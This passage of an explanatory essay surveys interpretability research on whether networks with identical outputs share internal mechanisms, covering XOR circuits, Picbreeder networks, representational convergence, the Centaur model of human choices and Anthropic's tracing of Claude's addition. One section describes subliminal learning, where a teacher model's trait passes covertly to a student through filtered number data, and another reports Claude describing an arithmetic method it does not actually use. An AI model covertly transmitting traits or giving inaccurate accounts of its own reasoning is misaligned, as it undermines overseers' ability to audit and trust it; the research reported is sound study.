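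### Many explanations for one small network

Even with a fixed level of description, complete access to a network may not lead to a single explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations, such as:

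(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

The first formula computes "A and B" along the way and the second never does, so they are different algorithms with the same output.

Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations in two ways. In the first, they removed parts of the network in every possible combination and found 85 smaller circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label the neurons in each circuit with logical operations that always agreed with the neurons' activity. They found an average of 535.8 sets of labels per circuit, or more than 45,000 explanations in all.

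The second way started from a formula and searched for neurons that carried its intermediate values. The researchers ran the network on one input, replaced the activity of the chosen neurons with their activity on another input, and checked whether the output changed as the formula predicted. They tried only two formulas, but found 159 ways to locate them in the network that passed every test, including at least one for each formula.

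Larger networks had more explanations. The median number found by the first method rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. As the contravariance principle would suggest, training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, at least up to four operations.

The network still has a definite mechanism. Its connections and activity are completely known, and the ambiguity arises when someone tries to summarise them as a simpler algorithm. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added in training, so there are few ways to test one explanation against another. A circuit that works after the rest of the network has been removed may also not be the one that the whole network relies on. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a good explanation should also account for the parts it leaves out. The results of Dhawan's circuit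 searches in flyvis similarly depended on what replaced the removed signals.

Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in just the last few layers of a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Nobody can count all the circuits in a large model, so it is unclear how bad the problem is there.

### The same picture from orderly and disorderly networks

Differences in mechanism can matter even when two networks give the same output for every input. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) examines small networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre and outputs the pixel's colour, so the finished picture shows the network's whole behaviour.

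The originals came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, while a program randomly changed the networks that drew them. One of these pictures is a skull. Kumar and colleagues kept the skull network's layout, gave it new random connection strengths, and trained it by the usual method, gradient descent, to draw the same skull. The new picture looks identical to the original.

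Every unit in such a network has a value at every pixel, so the researchers could also draw each unit as a picture. In the original network, the left and right sides of the skull are symmetrical from an early layer onwards, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the copy, the units show a patchwork, and the two sides match only in the final layer.

Two formulas for the brightness of a symmetrical picture show why this matters. Let x be the distance to the right of the centre line, negative on the left:

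brightness = w · |x|

brightness = w₁ · max(x, 0) + w₂ · max(−x, 0)

If all the weights are 1, the pictures are identical. Doubling w brightens both sides of the first picture equally, but doubling w₁ brightens only the right side of the second. Kumar and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they varied single weights in the two skull networks. In the original, changing one weight altered the height of the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. In the copy, changing a single weight distorted the picture in ways that had no obvious meaning.

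The researchers chose which of these changes to illustrate, although they tried to show each network at its best and released the full set. They also checked that the disorder did not appear only because they were looking at individual units instead of mixtures of them. But they analysed only a few pictures in depth, and people had bred the originals over many generations, perhaps favouring networks that varied in interesting ways. Extending the findings to large language models relies on analogy, which is much weaker evidence.

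If the finding holds more generally, two networks that behave identically now could behave differently after further training. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) claims, for example, that orderly networks are less prone to lose old skills as they learn new ones. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes adding a term to the training score that rewards regular patterns like those in the Picbreeder networks.

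### When a task determines the internal activity

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) identifies conditions under which the internal activity of a linear network with one hidden layer reflects its task. The hidden units in such a network can be mixed freely without changing the output. Mixing them can almost arbitrarily change the network's similarity matrix, which lists how alike the hidden activity is for every pair of inputs. In one demonstration, the hidden activity for a set of items formed the outline of an elephant while the outputs stayed correct.

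The similarities are unique if the hidden activity and the output weights together are as small as the task allows. Braun and colleagues proved that networks have this property when they are as robust as possible to random errors in their weights. Neither robustness to noisy inputs nor accuracy on new data guarantees this property.

A network with one hidden unit shows the difference. Its output is w₂ · w₁ · x, and the task is to output x, so the two weights must multiply to 1. The weights could be 1 and 1, or 10 and 0.1. An error in the input has the same effect on either network, because only the product matters. Now add independent random errors with variance σ² to both weights. For an input of 1, the average squared error in the output is

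σ²(w₁² + w₂²) + σ⁴

When σ is small, this is about 2σ² for the weights 1 and 1, but about 100σ² for 10 and 0.1. Weights of equal size make it smallest, so the hidden unit's activity must equal x or −x.

Synapses are noisy, so brains may be under similar pressure. Braun and colleagues suggest that this could be one reason brains and artificial networks sometimes have similar internal activity. The trained models of the fly's compass that failed after 1% changes in their connections were evidently under too little of this pressure.

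Nonlinear networks can also produce the same outputs with different internals. Braun and colleagues trained a nonlinear network to recognise handwritten digits, then reshaped its hidden activity into a picture of two elephants without changing its answer for any training image. They also added redundant units to such networks without changing the output at all. As in the linear case, the altered networks generally got worse faster than the originals when the researchers added noise to the weights.

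These results also weaken the evidence from comparisons that predict brain recordings from weighted combinations of a model's units. When one linear network was used to predict another in this way, accuracy depended mainly on which kind of solution each network had, and much less on whether the two computed the same function. A network that also carried information irrelevant to its task often predicted well because it had more information to combine. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected something similar of the grid-cell models.

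Training can also favour one solution over another. *Learning the identity* (2026) examined networks that only had to reproduce their input. Gradient descent favoured pairs of layers that each altered the signal considerably and together restored it, rather than the obvious solution in which each layer passes the input on unchanged. The result held for different random starting points.

### Learning from another model's outputs

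AI developers often train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The skull copy was such a student. It learned the original's output at every pixel but did not acquire the original's orderly internals. However, it started from new random weights, and a student that starts from the same weights as its teacher may come to resemble the teacher much more closely.

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an example that they named subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the procedure. The researchers tell a language model that it loves cats and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They filter out anything that refers to cats, then train a fresh copy of the same model on the numbers. The copy never sees the instruction, but after training it names cats as its favourite animal more often than before.

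Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, its output on number tasks is 2u + v, and its preference for cats is u. Teacher and student both start with u = v = 0. The teacher's u then rises to 1, which gives it a preference for cats. On number tasks, the teacher now outputs 2 and the student outputs 0.

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output, so the student's u rises twice as fast as its v. The student reaches an output of 2 at u = 0.8 and v = 0.4, and has picked up most of the liking for cats from numbers alone. A student that started at u = −1 and v = 4 would already output 2, so training would leave it unchanged and it would still dislike cats.

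More generally, let δ be the difference between the teacher's weights and the shared starting weights, and let J be the matrix that gives the effect of small weight changes on the training outputs. The student's first step is proportional to JᵀJδ. Its overlap with the teacher's own change is

δᵀJᵀJδ = ‖Jδ‖²

which can't be negative. For small changes, then, imitation never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. It need not bring the student all the way, as the example's final weights show.

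There is evidence that part of the teacher's internal state passes to the student. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that Blank and colleagues found that an instruction such as "you love cats" has nearly the same effect as adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity. During training, the student learns a pattern that points in a similar direction. This is a match in one respect, between two models that started out identical.

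It is less clear what the student has learned. The same paper points out that a student of an owl-loving teacher might have acquired a preference for owls or only a tendency to mention them. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students also become more likely to show traits related to the teacher's, so the numbers may carry a vague signal.

Researchers also disagree about when the effect occurs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that the effect doesn't require such add-ons. Cloud and colleagues had failed to pass traits between models with different starting points, but in the newer study traits passed even when teacher and student differed in their starting weights, original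 training text, size or design. Its experiments used base models, which have not yet been trained as chat assistants, and this may explain some of the difference.

If that result holds up, the argument from a shared starting point explains only some cases, and a trait passing from one model to another is not good evidence that the two have the same internals. The weights of a student with a different architecture don't correspond one-to-one with the teacher's, so the student must produce the trait through a different change to its weights.

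### Whether separately trained networks converge

Other research suggests that capable networks become more alike internally even without copying each other. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains it as the claim that models converge on a common representation of the world as they grow larger and better, whatever their design and whether they learn from pictures or text. Huh and colleagues tested this by checking whether different models place the same items close together in their internal activity, and found that more capable models had more similar groupings. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but adds that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to.

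The strength of the evidence depends on how researchers measure similarity. One approach compares neighbours by listing the pictures that each model represents as most similar to, say, a picture of a dog, and counting how many are on both lists. Another compares the whole arrangement, including distances. If one model places four items at 0, 1, 5 and 6 along a line, and another places them at 0, 1, 50 and 90, each item has the same nearest neighbour in both models, but the distances are very different.

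In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues asked how much of the similarity would arise by chance. Researchers often report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other, and larger models have more layers to compare. Two 10-layer models give 100 comparisons and two 50-layer models give 2,500, so the best score will tend to be higher for larger models even if the models haven't converged. They corrected for this by shuffling the items, which destroys any real correspondence, and measuring the similarity that remained.

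*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that, after the correction, larger models were no longer clearly more alike in their overall arrangement of items. They were still more alike in which items were neighbours, but not in the distances between those neighbours. The evidence supports a weaker kind of convergence than Huh and colleagues proposed.

Even if two models closely agreed on which items are neighbours, that would not mean they use the same algorithm. The comparison covers only where items end up in each model's activity. It leaves out the steps that put them there and what later layers do with them. Braun and colleagues showed that networks with the same similarities between items in their hidden layers can compute different functions, because their output weights can differ.

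In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the correction may have removed too much. They found that how it handles the best match over layers can make the trend in overall arrangement vanish, so the stronger form of convergence remains an open question. They also found that, for models trained separately, the training procedure and objective determine which kinds of agreement appear reliably across runs. Two models may therefore be alike because developers trained them similarly rather than because there is only one good way to represent the world.

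## Claims that language models think as people do

In July 2025, the cognitive scientist Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur, a language model that predicts what people will choose in psychology experiments. Like the virtual flies that copied recorded movements, Centaur learned only from behaviour. Binz and colleagues nevertheless presented it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind.

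### How Centaur learned to copy people

Centaur's training data, Psych-101, contains more than ten million decisions by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. According to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, the experiments range from risk-taking and learning from rewards to moral dilemmas. Binz and colleagues rewrote each participant's session as text, including the choices. They then trained a small add-on to Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, while leaving the model's original weights fixed.

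Training raised the probability that the model gave to each person's actual next choice. This is behaviour cloning, with the session so far as the situation and the next choice as the action. The score is

loss = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(cₜ)

where cₜ is the person's choice at step t, p(cₜ) is the probability that the model gave it beforehand, and T is the number of choices. Guessing between two options scores log 2, or 0.69, and perfect prediction scores 0.

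For the main test, the team trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. Centaur predicted people's choices better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments, according to *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a critique by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues.

Binz and colleagues also tried new versions of familiar tasks. In the two-step task, a player picks one of two rockets. Each rocket flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30%. The player then trades with one of two aliens there, whose chances of giving treasure slowly change.

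Suppose a player takes rocket 1, lands on rocket 2's usual planet and finds treasure. A player who repeats whatever worked last time will take rocket 1 again, while one who plans ahead will switch to rocket 2. If each rocket reaches its usual planet 70% of the time, and the best alien gives treasure 80% of the time on rocket 2's planet and 40% on rocket 1's, the chance of treasure is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68 with rocket 2 and only 0.52 with rocket 1. People mix the two strategies in different proportions. When Centaur played by itself, the mix varied across its runs in much the same way.

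The team then replaced the rockets with flying carpets, a story that was not in Centaur's training data. Centaur scored 0.51, a cognitive model 0.61, and Llama without the extra training 0.63. These scores mean that the models typically gave the person's choice a probability of 60%, 54% and 53%, respectively.

Zimmer (2025) described two more tests in The New York Times. Centaur tended to get right the same logical reasoning questions that people get right, though the questions were not in its training data. Like human observers, it predicted human players' moves in games similar to Rock, Paper, Scissors better than it predicted moves generated by an equation.

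These tests all measure whether Centaur's behaviour matches people's, and the new tasks show that the match is broad. Binz and colleagues concluded that Centaur has "tremendous potential for guiding the development of cognitive theories". Russ Poldrack of Stanford University told Zimmer that Centaur was the first model to do all these types of task just as a human subject would.

### Predicting choices and making them

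When Centaur predicts a person's next choice, its input includes the choices that person actually made earlier. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) also tested Centaur when the only earlier choices in its input were its own.

Suppose that a person plays slot machine 1 fifty times, notices that machine 2 has started to pay better, and then plays machine 2 fifty times. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right on 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but it would never switch machines if it made the choices itself.

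Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur and Llama on a task in which one option gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds swapped after 50 trials. Both had to predict the choices of a standard learning model, which, like people, switches options within several trials of the swap. Centaur predicted these choices better than Llama did. But when the two played the task themselves, Centaur switched less clearly than Llama, and in some runs it never switched.

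The second task did use human data. People explore more when they have six choices left than when they have only one, because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a cognitive model did, but when it made the choices itself, it did not explore more with six choices left. The third task was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people work out an unstated rule for sorting cards and have to adapt when it changes. Centaur, which had not been trained on this test, made far more errors than people, both by sticking to the old rule and by losing track of the right one.

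Ross and Bagnell's work on behaviour cloning suggests an explanation for these failures. Centaur learned only from sessions that people produced, so a few unusual choices of its own may lead to a session unlike any in its training data. Whatever the cause, the failures are better evidence about mechanism than Centaur's successes. Many different systems can predict a person's next choice from the previous ones, but a system that chose as people do would also have explored more when it had more choices left.

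### Long lists and missing instructions

Bowers and colleagues also tested Centaur on tasks beyond human ability. Bowers told Science magazine that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, compared with about seven for a person (quoted in ArnoldIT's *The human mind in software it is alive*, 2025). It would also respond in 1 millisecond if prompted to, which no person can do.

The memory result has a simple explanation, which is that a person has to hold the digits in mind, while a transformer can look back at them in its input. Both will answer correctly on short lists, so the difference shows only on longer ones. The reaction time is weaker evidence about Centaur's mechanism, because it was presumably a number the model wrote and not the time it took to run. It does suggest that Centaur had not learned how fast people can react.

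*Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that Binz and colleagues had not tested the model severely enough. Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) explains that, by this standard, data support a claim only if the method could have shown the claim to be false. Predicting how new participants behave in the same experiments is a fair test of prediction, but if those experiments never use lists too long for people to remember, they can't reveal that the model has a different kind of memory.

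Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed information from the text instead. They took the four tasks on which Centaur had best captured human behaviour and changed what the model could read:

| What Centaur could read | Tasks on which it beat the cognitive models |
|---|---|
| Everything except the instructions | 4 of 4 |
| Only the participant's choices | 2 of 4 |
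| An order to always output J, in place of the instructions | 4 of 4 |

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. For example, people may tend to repeat or alternate their choices, and a model can use this pattern to predict the next choice without knowing what the choices are about. The result with choices alone supports their conclusion, because the model had no other information.

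The result with the order to output J is harder to interpret. Centaur was trained to predict what participants do, not to obey commands. The text still included the participant's earlier choices, which didn't follow the order, so a good predictor shouldn't have followed it either. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reported that Centaur kept choosing the correct answers, but Liu and Ding measured agreement with people's choices, correct or not.

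Centaur did significantly better with the full text than with any of the changed versions, so it evidently uses some of the information that Liu and Ding removed. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that four tasks were not enough to refute the wider research programme, but that the study had shifted the burden of proof. The Centaur team did not respond to Live Science before publication.

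### Brain activity and learning signals

Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur's internal activity with brain scans of people playing the two-step task. For each person and brain region, they fitted a weighted mixture of Centaur's internal activity to part of the data and used it to predict the rest. The correlation between predicted and measured activity reached about 0.37. Centaur predicted brain activity better than Llama did, though the difference shrank in the later layers.

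Like other comparisons based on weighted mixtures, this one suggests that the model and the brain carry some of the same information, but it doesn't show that their individual components match. Some of this overlap could arise even if the people and the model used different algorithms, because both were given the same game.

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) tried to show that such a match is easy to obtain. They gave ordinary language models an example of brain activity in 14 regions and asked them to write similar numbers for each decision. The models' numbers had an average correlation of up to 0.93 with the human data.

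But this correlation can be high even if a model predicts no change in activity from one decision to the next. Suppose that activity is always close to 5 in one region, 3 in another and 1 in a third. A model that predicts 5, 3 and 1 every time will score close to 1. Centaur's score, by contrast, depended on predicting the changes within each region. Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge that the two figures are not comparable and that their models may have reproduced stable differences between regions.

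Their behavioural comparison has a similar problem. Five language models without Centaur's training scored between 0.54 and 0.58 on the two-step task, close to Centaur's 0.51 (lower is better). But the models had access to which choices would be rewarded on the current trial, which a player can't know. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed this information for two of the models, their scores rose to 0.67 and 0.69, about as bad as guessing. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ordinary language models predict people as well as Centaur does.

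Da Pelo and colleagues also checked Centaur for four features from theories of human learning. They concluded that it had one, keeping information between a choice and its outcome, but lacked the other three: a limited memory, learning from each outcome, and planning with knowledge of where the rockets usually go.

Centaur clearly lacks a human memory limit, but Da Pelo and colleagues' other two judgements are less secure. They inferred from Centaur's fixed weights that it doesn't learn during the game, and from its lack of an explicit representation of the rockets' destinations that it doesn't plan. But a network can store and update estimates in its activity without changing its weights, and only examining that activity can show whether Centaur does this.

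A standard theory of learning from reward specifies what to look for. If V is the estimated value of an option, r is the reward and α is the learning rate, the estimate changes by

V ← V + α(r − V)

For example, if V is 0.5, α is 0.2 and the player finds treasure worth 1, the error r − V is 0.5 and the estimate rises to 0.6. An algorithmic match would require the model to compute the error and the new estimate, and to use that estimate in its next choice.

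Some evidence for this comes from Llama 3 70B, a close relative of Centaur. In 2024, Can Demircan and colleagues, including Binz, studied Llama on simple reward-learning tasks. They found internal signals that closely followed a more general version of this error, and altering the signals disrupted the model's estimates of value. This supports a partial algorithmic match with the theory. Dopamine neurons in animals also signal such errors, so the match may extend to brains. Finding the signals in Llama doesn't show that Centaur uses them in the same way after its further training, but the experiment could be repeated on Centaur.

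### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. They describe two parallel paths. One estimates the answer at around 92. The other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This method gives the right answer whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from it.

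When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own internal method for doing it. Both its answer and its explanation match those of a person who adds in columns, so someone who relied on them would infer the wrong algorithm.

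To find the two paths, the researchers trained a substitute network to reproduce the activity of parts of the model. Its units, called features, are easier to interpret than the model's own. One feature is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. For each prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly the active features influenced one another and the answer, and drew the main influences as a graph.

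A graph built from a substitute network might not match the original model, so the researchers tested their graphs by changing features in the original and running it. In one example, they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, it answered Sacramento. This is strong evidence that the model first identifies the state and then finds its capital, because a model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin would not respond this way.

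The same kind of intervention could distinguish the two methods of adding. Without the carry, the column method would give 85 for 36 + 59. If Claude works as the graph indicates, suppressing the last-digit path should leave an answer that is about the right size but may end in the wrong digit.

Anthropic says that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. The graphs also don't explain why the model attends to some earlier words and not others. A person needed several hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words.

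The addition result is good evidence that Claude doesn't add in columns, but people don't always do so either. Many estimate the answer or check the last digit separately. Anthropic did not compare Claude's steps with measurements from people doing the same sums, so the model may still have something in common with human mental arithmetic.

Other language models seem to share part of Claude's method. *A geometric calculator*, by Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, describes a model that splits an addition problem into several smaller problems. For 6 + 8, it separately finds the remainders after dividing the answer by 2, 5 and 10, which are 0, 4 and 4. The remainder after dividing by 10 is the last digit, which Claude also computes separately.

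In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark compared EleutherAI's GPT-J and Pythia and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. All three models represented numbers similarly, as positions on several circles and along a line. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the models add by combining these positions, much as in the Clock method for modular addition. This is evidence that separately trained models partly share an algorithm. In 2024, however, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had described the arithmetic of some of the same models as many small rules, each covering certain ranges or patterns of numbers. As with the Clock and the Pizza, whether two models add in the same way depends partly on how finely a researcher describes the steps.

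Anthropic also found a case in which a single model produced matching answers in different languages through a partly shared process. When its researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages, many of the same features for smallness and opposites became active, and separate features determined the language of the reply.

### What functionalism requires

Some philosophers argue that a machine could think as people do even if it had no neurons. Hilary Putnam introduced this view, functionalism, in his 1960 paper *Minds and Machines*. Functionalism defines a mental state by what causes it, how it affects other mental states, and what behaviour it produces. Pain, for instance, is a state that injury usually causes and that leads to worry, a wish for it to stop, and wincing.

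Functionalists therefore don't require the components to match. They hold that a silicon chip could be in pain if one of its states had the right role. But matching outputs, such as wincing when hit, would not be enough, because the role also includes the state's effects on other internal states.

Putnam compared mental states to the states of an abstract machine, whose rules specify the next state as well as the output. By that standard, Moore's two boxes with a button and a light are organised differently, although their lights always match. Block's lookup table would not count as a thinker if thinking requires states that interact as a person's do.

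Da Pelo and colleagues call Centaur's creators functionalists for drawing conclusions about cognition mainly from matching behaviour, but note that this view is close to behaviourism, which considers only behaviour. A functionalist in Putnam's sense would want to know whether Centaur has internal states that function as beliefs about the rockets, expectations of treasure and surprise at the outcome. The signals that Demircan and colleagues found in Llama are the right kind of evidence for such states, because the signals have causes and effects inside the model.

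A functionalist also has to decide how similar the organisation of two systems must be for them to share a mental state. If every intermediate step has to match, two people who add 36 and 59 by different methods may not count as having the same thought. If only broad roles matter, a system with a very different memory might still count as expecting a reward. The experiments can show which internal states a model has and what they do, but not how much similarity is enough.

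### When prediction is enough

For some purposes, the mechanism doesn't matter. Namazova and colleagues compare Centaur with AlphaFold, an AI system that biologists find useful for predicting the shapes of proteins even though it doesn't model how they fold. Similarly, psychologists could use a program that reliably behaved like a participant to try out an experiment before recruiting people.

A good predictor can also help theorists. Binz told Zimmer that Centaur doesn't yet point to a new theory of the mind, but he hopes it can serve as a benchmark. If Centaur predicts people's choices much better than a theory does, the theory misses some regularity in those choices, which researchers could then look for and try to explain.

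Critics think this still falls short of the main goal. "The goal is not prediction," the cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan told Zimmer. "The goal is understanding." *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, and argues that the same approach would probably work on any data with statistical regularities, including data that didn't come from people. On this view, Centaur's success shows that people's choices contain patterns but doesn't show what produces them.

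A model's mechanism matters even to someone who wants only predictions, because it affects what the model does in untested situations. Centaur still worked when a familiar game was given a new story, but it did badly on card sorting and recalled far more digits than people do. A psychologist who wanted to use it for a new kind of experiment would first have to compare its behaviour with people's on a similar task.
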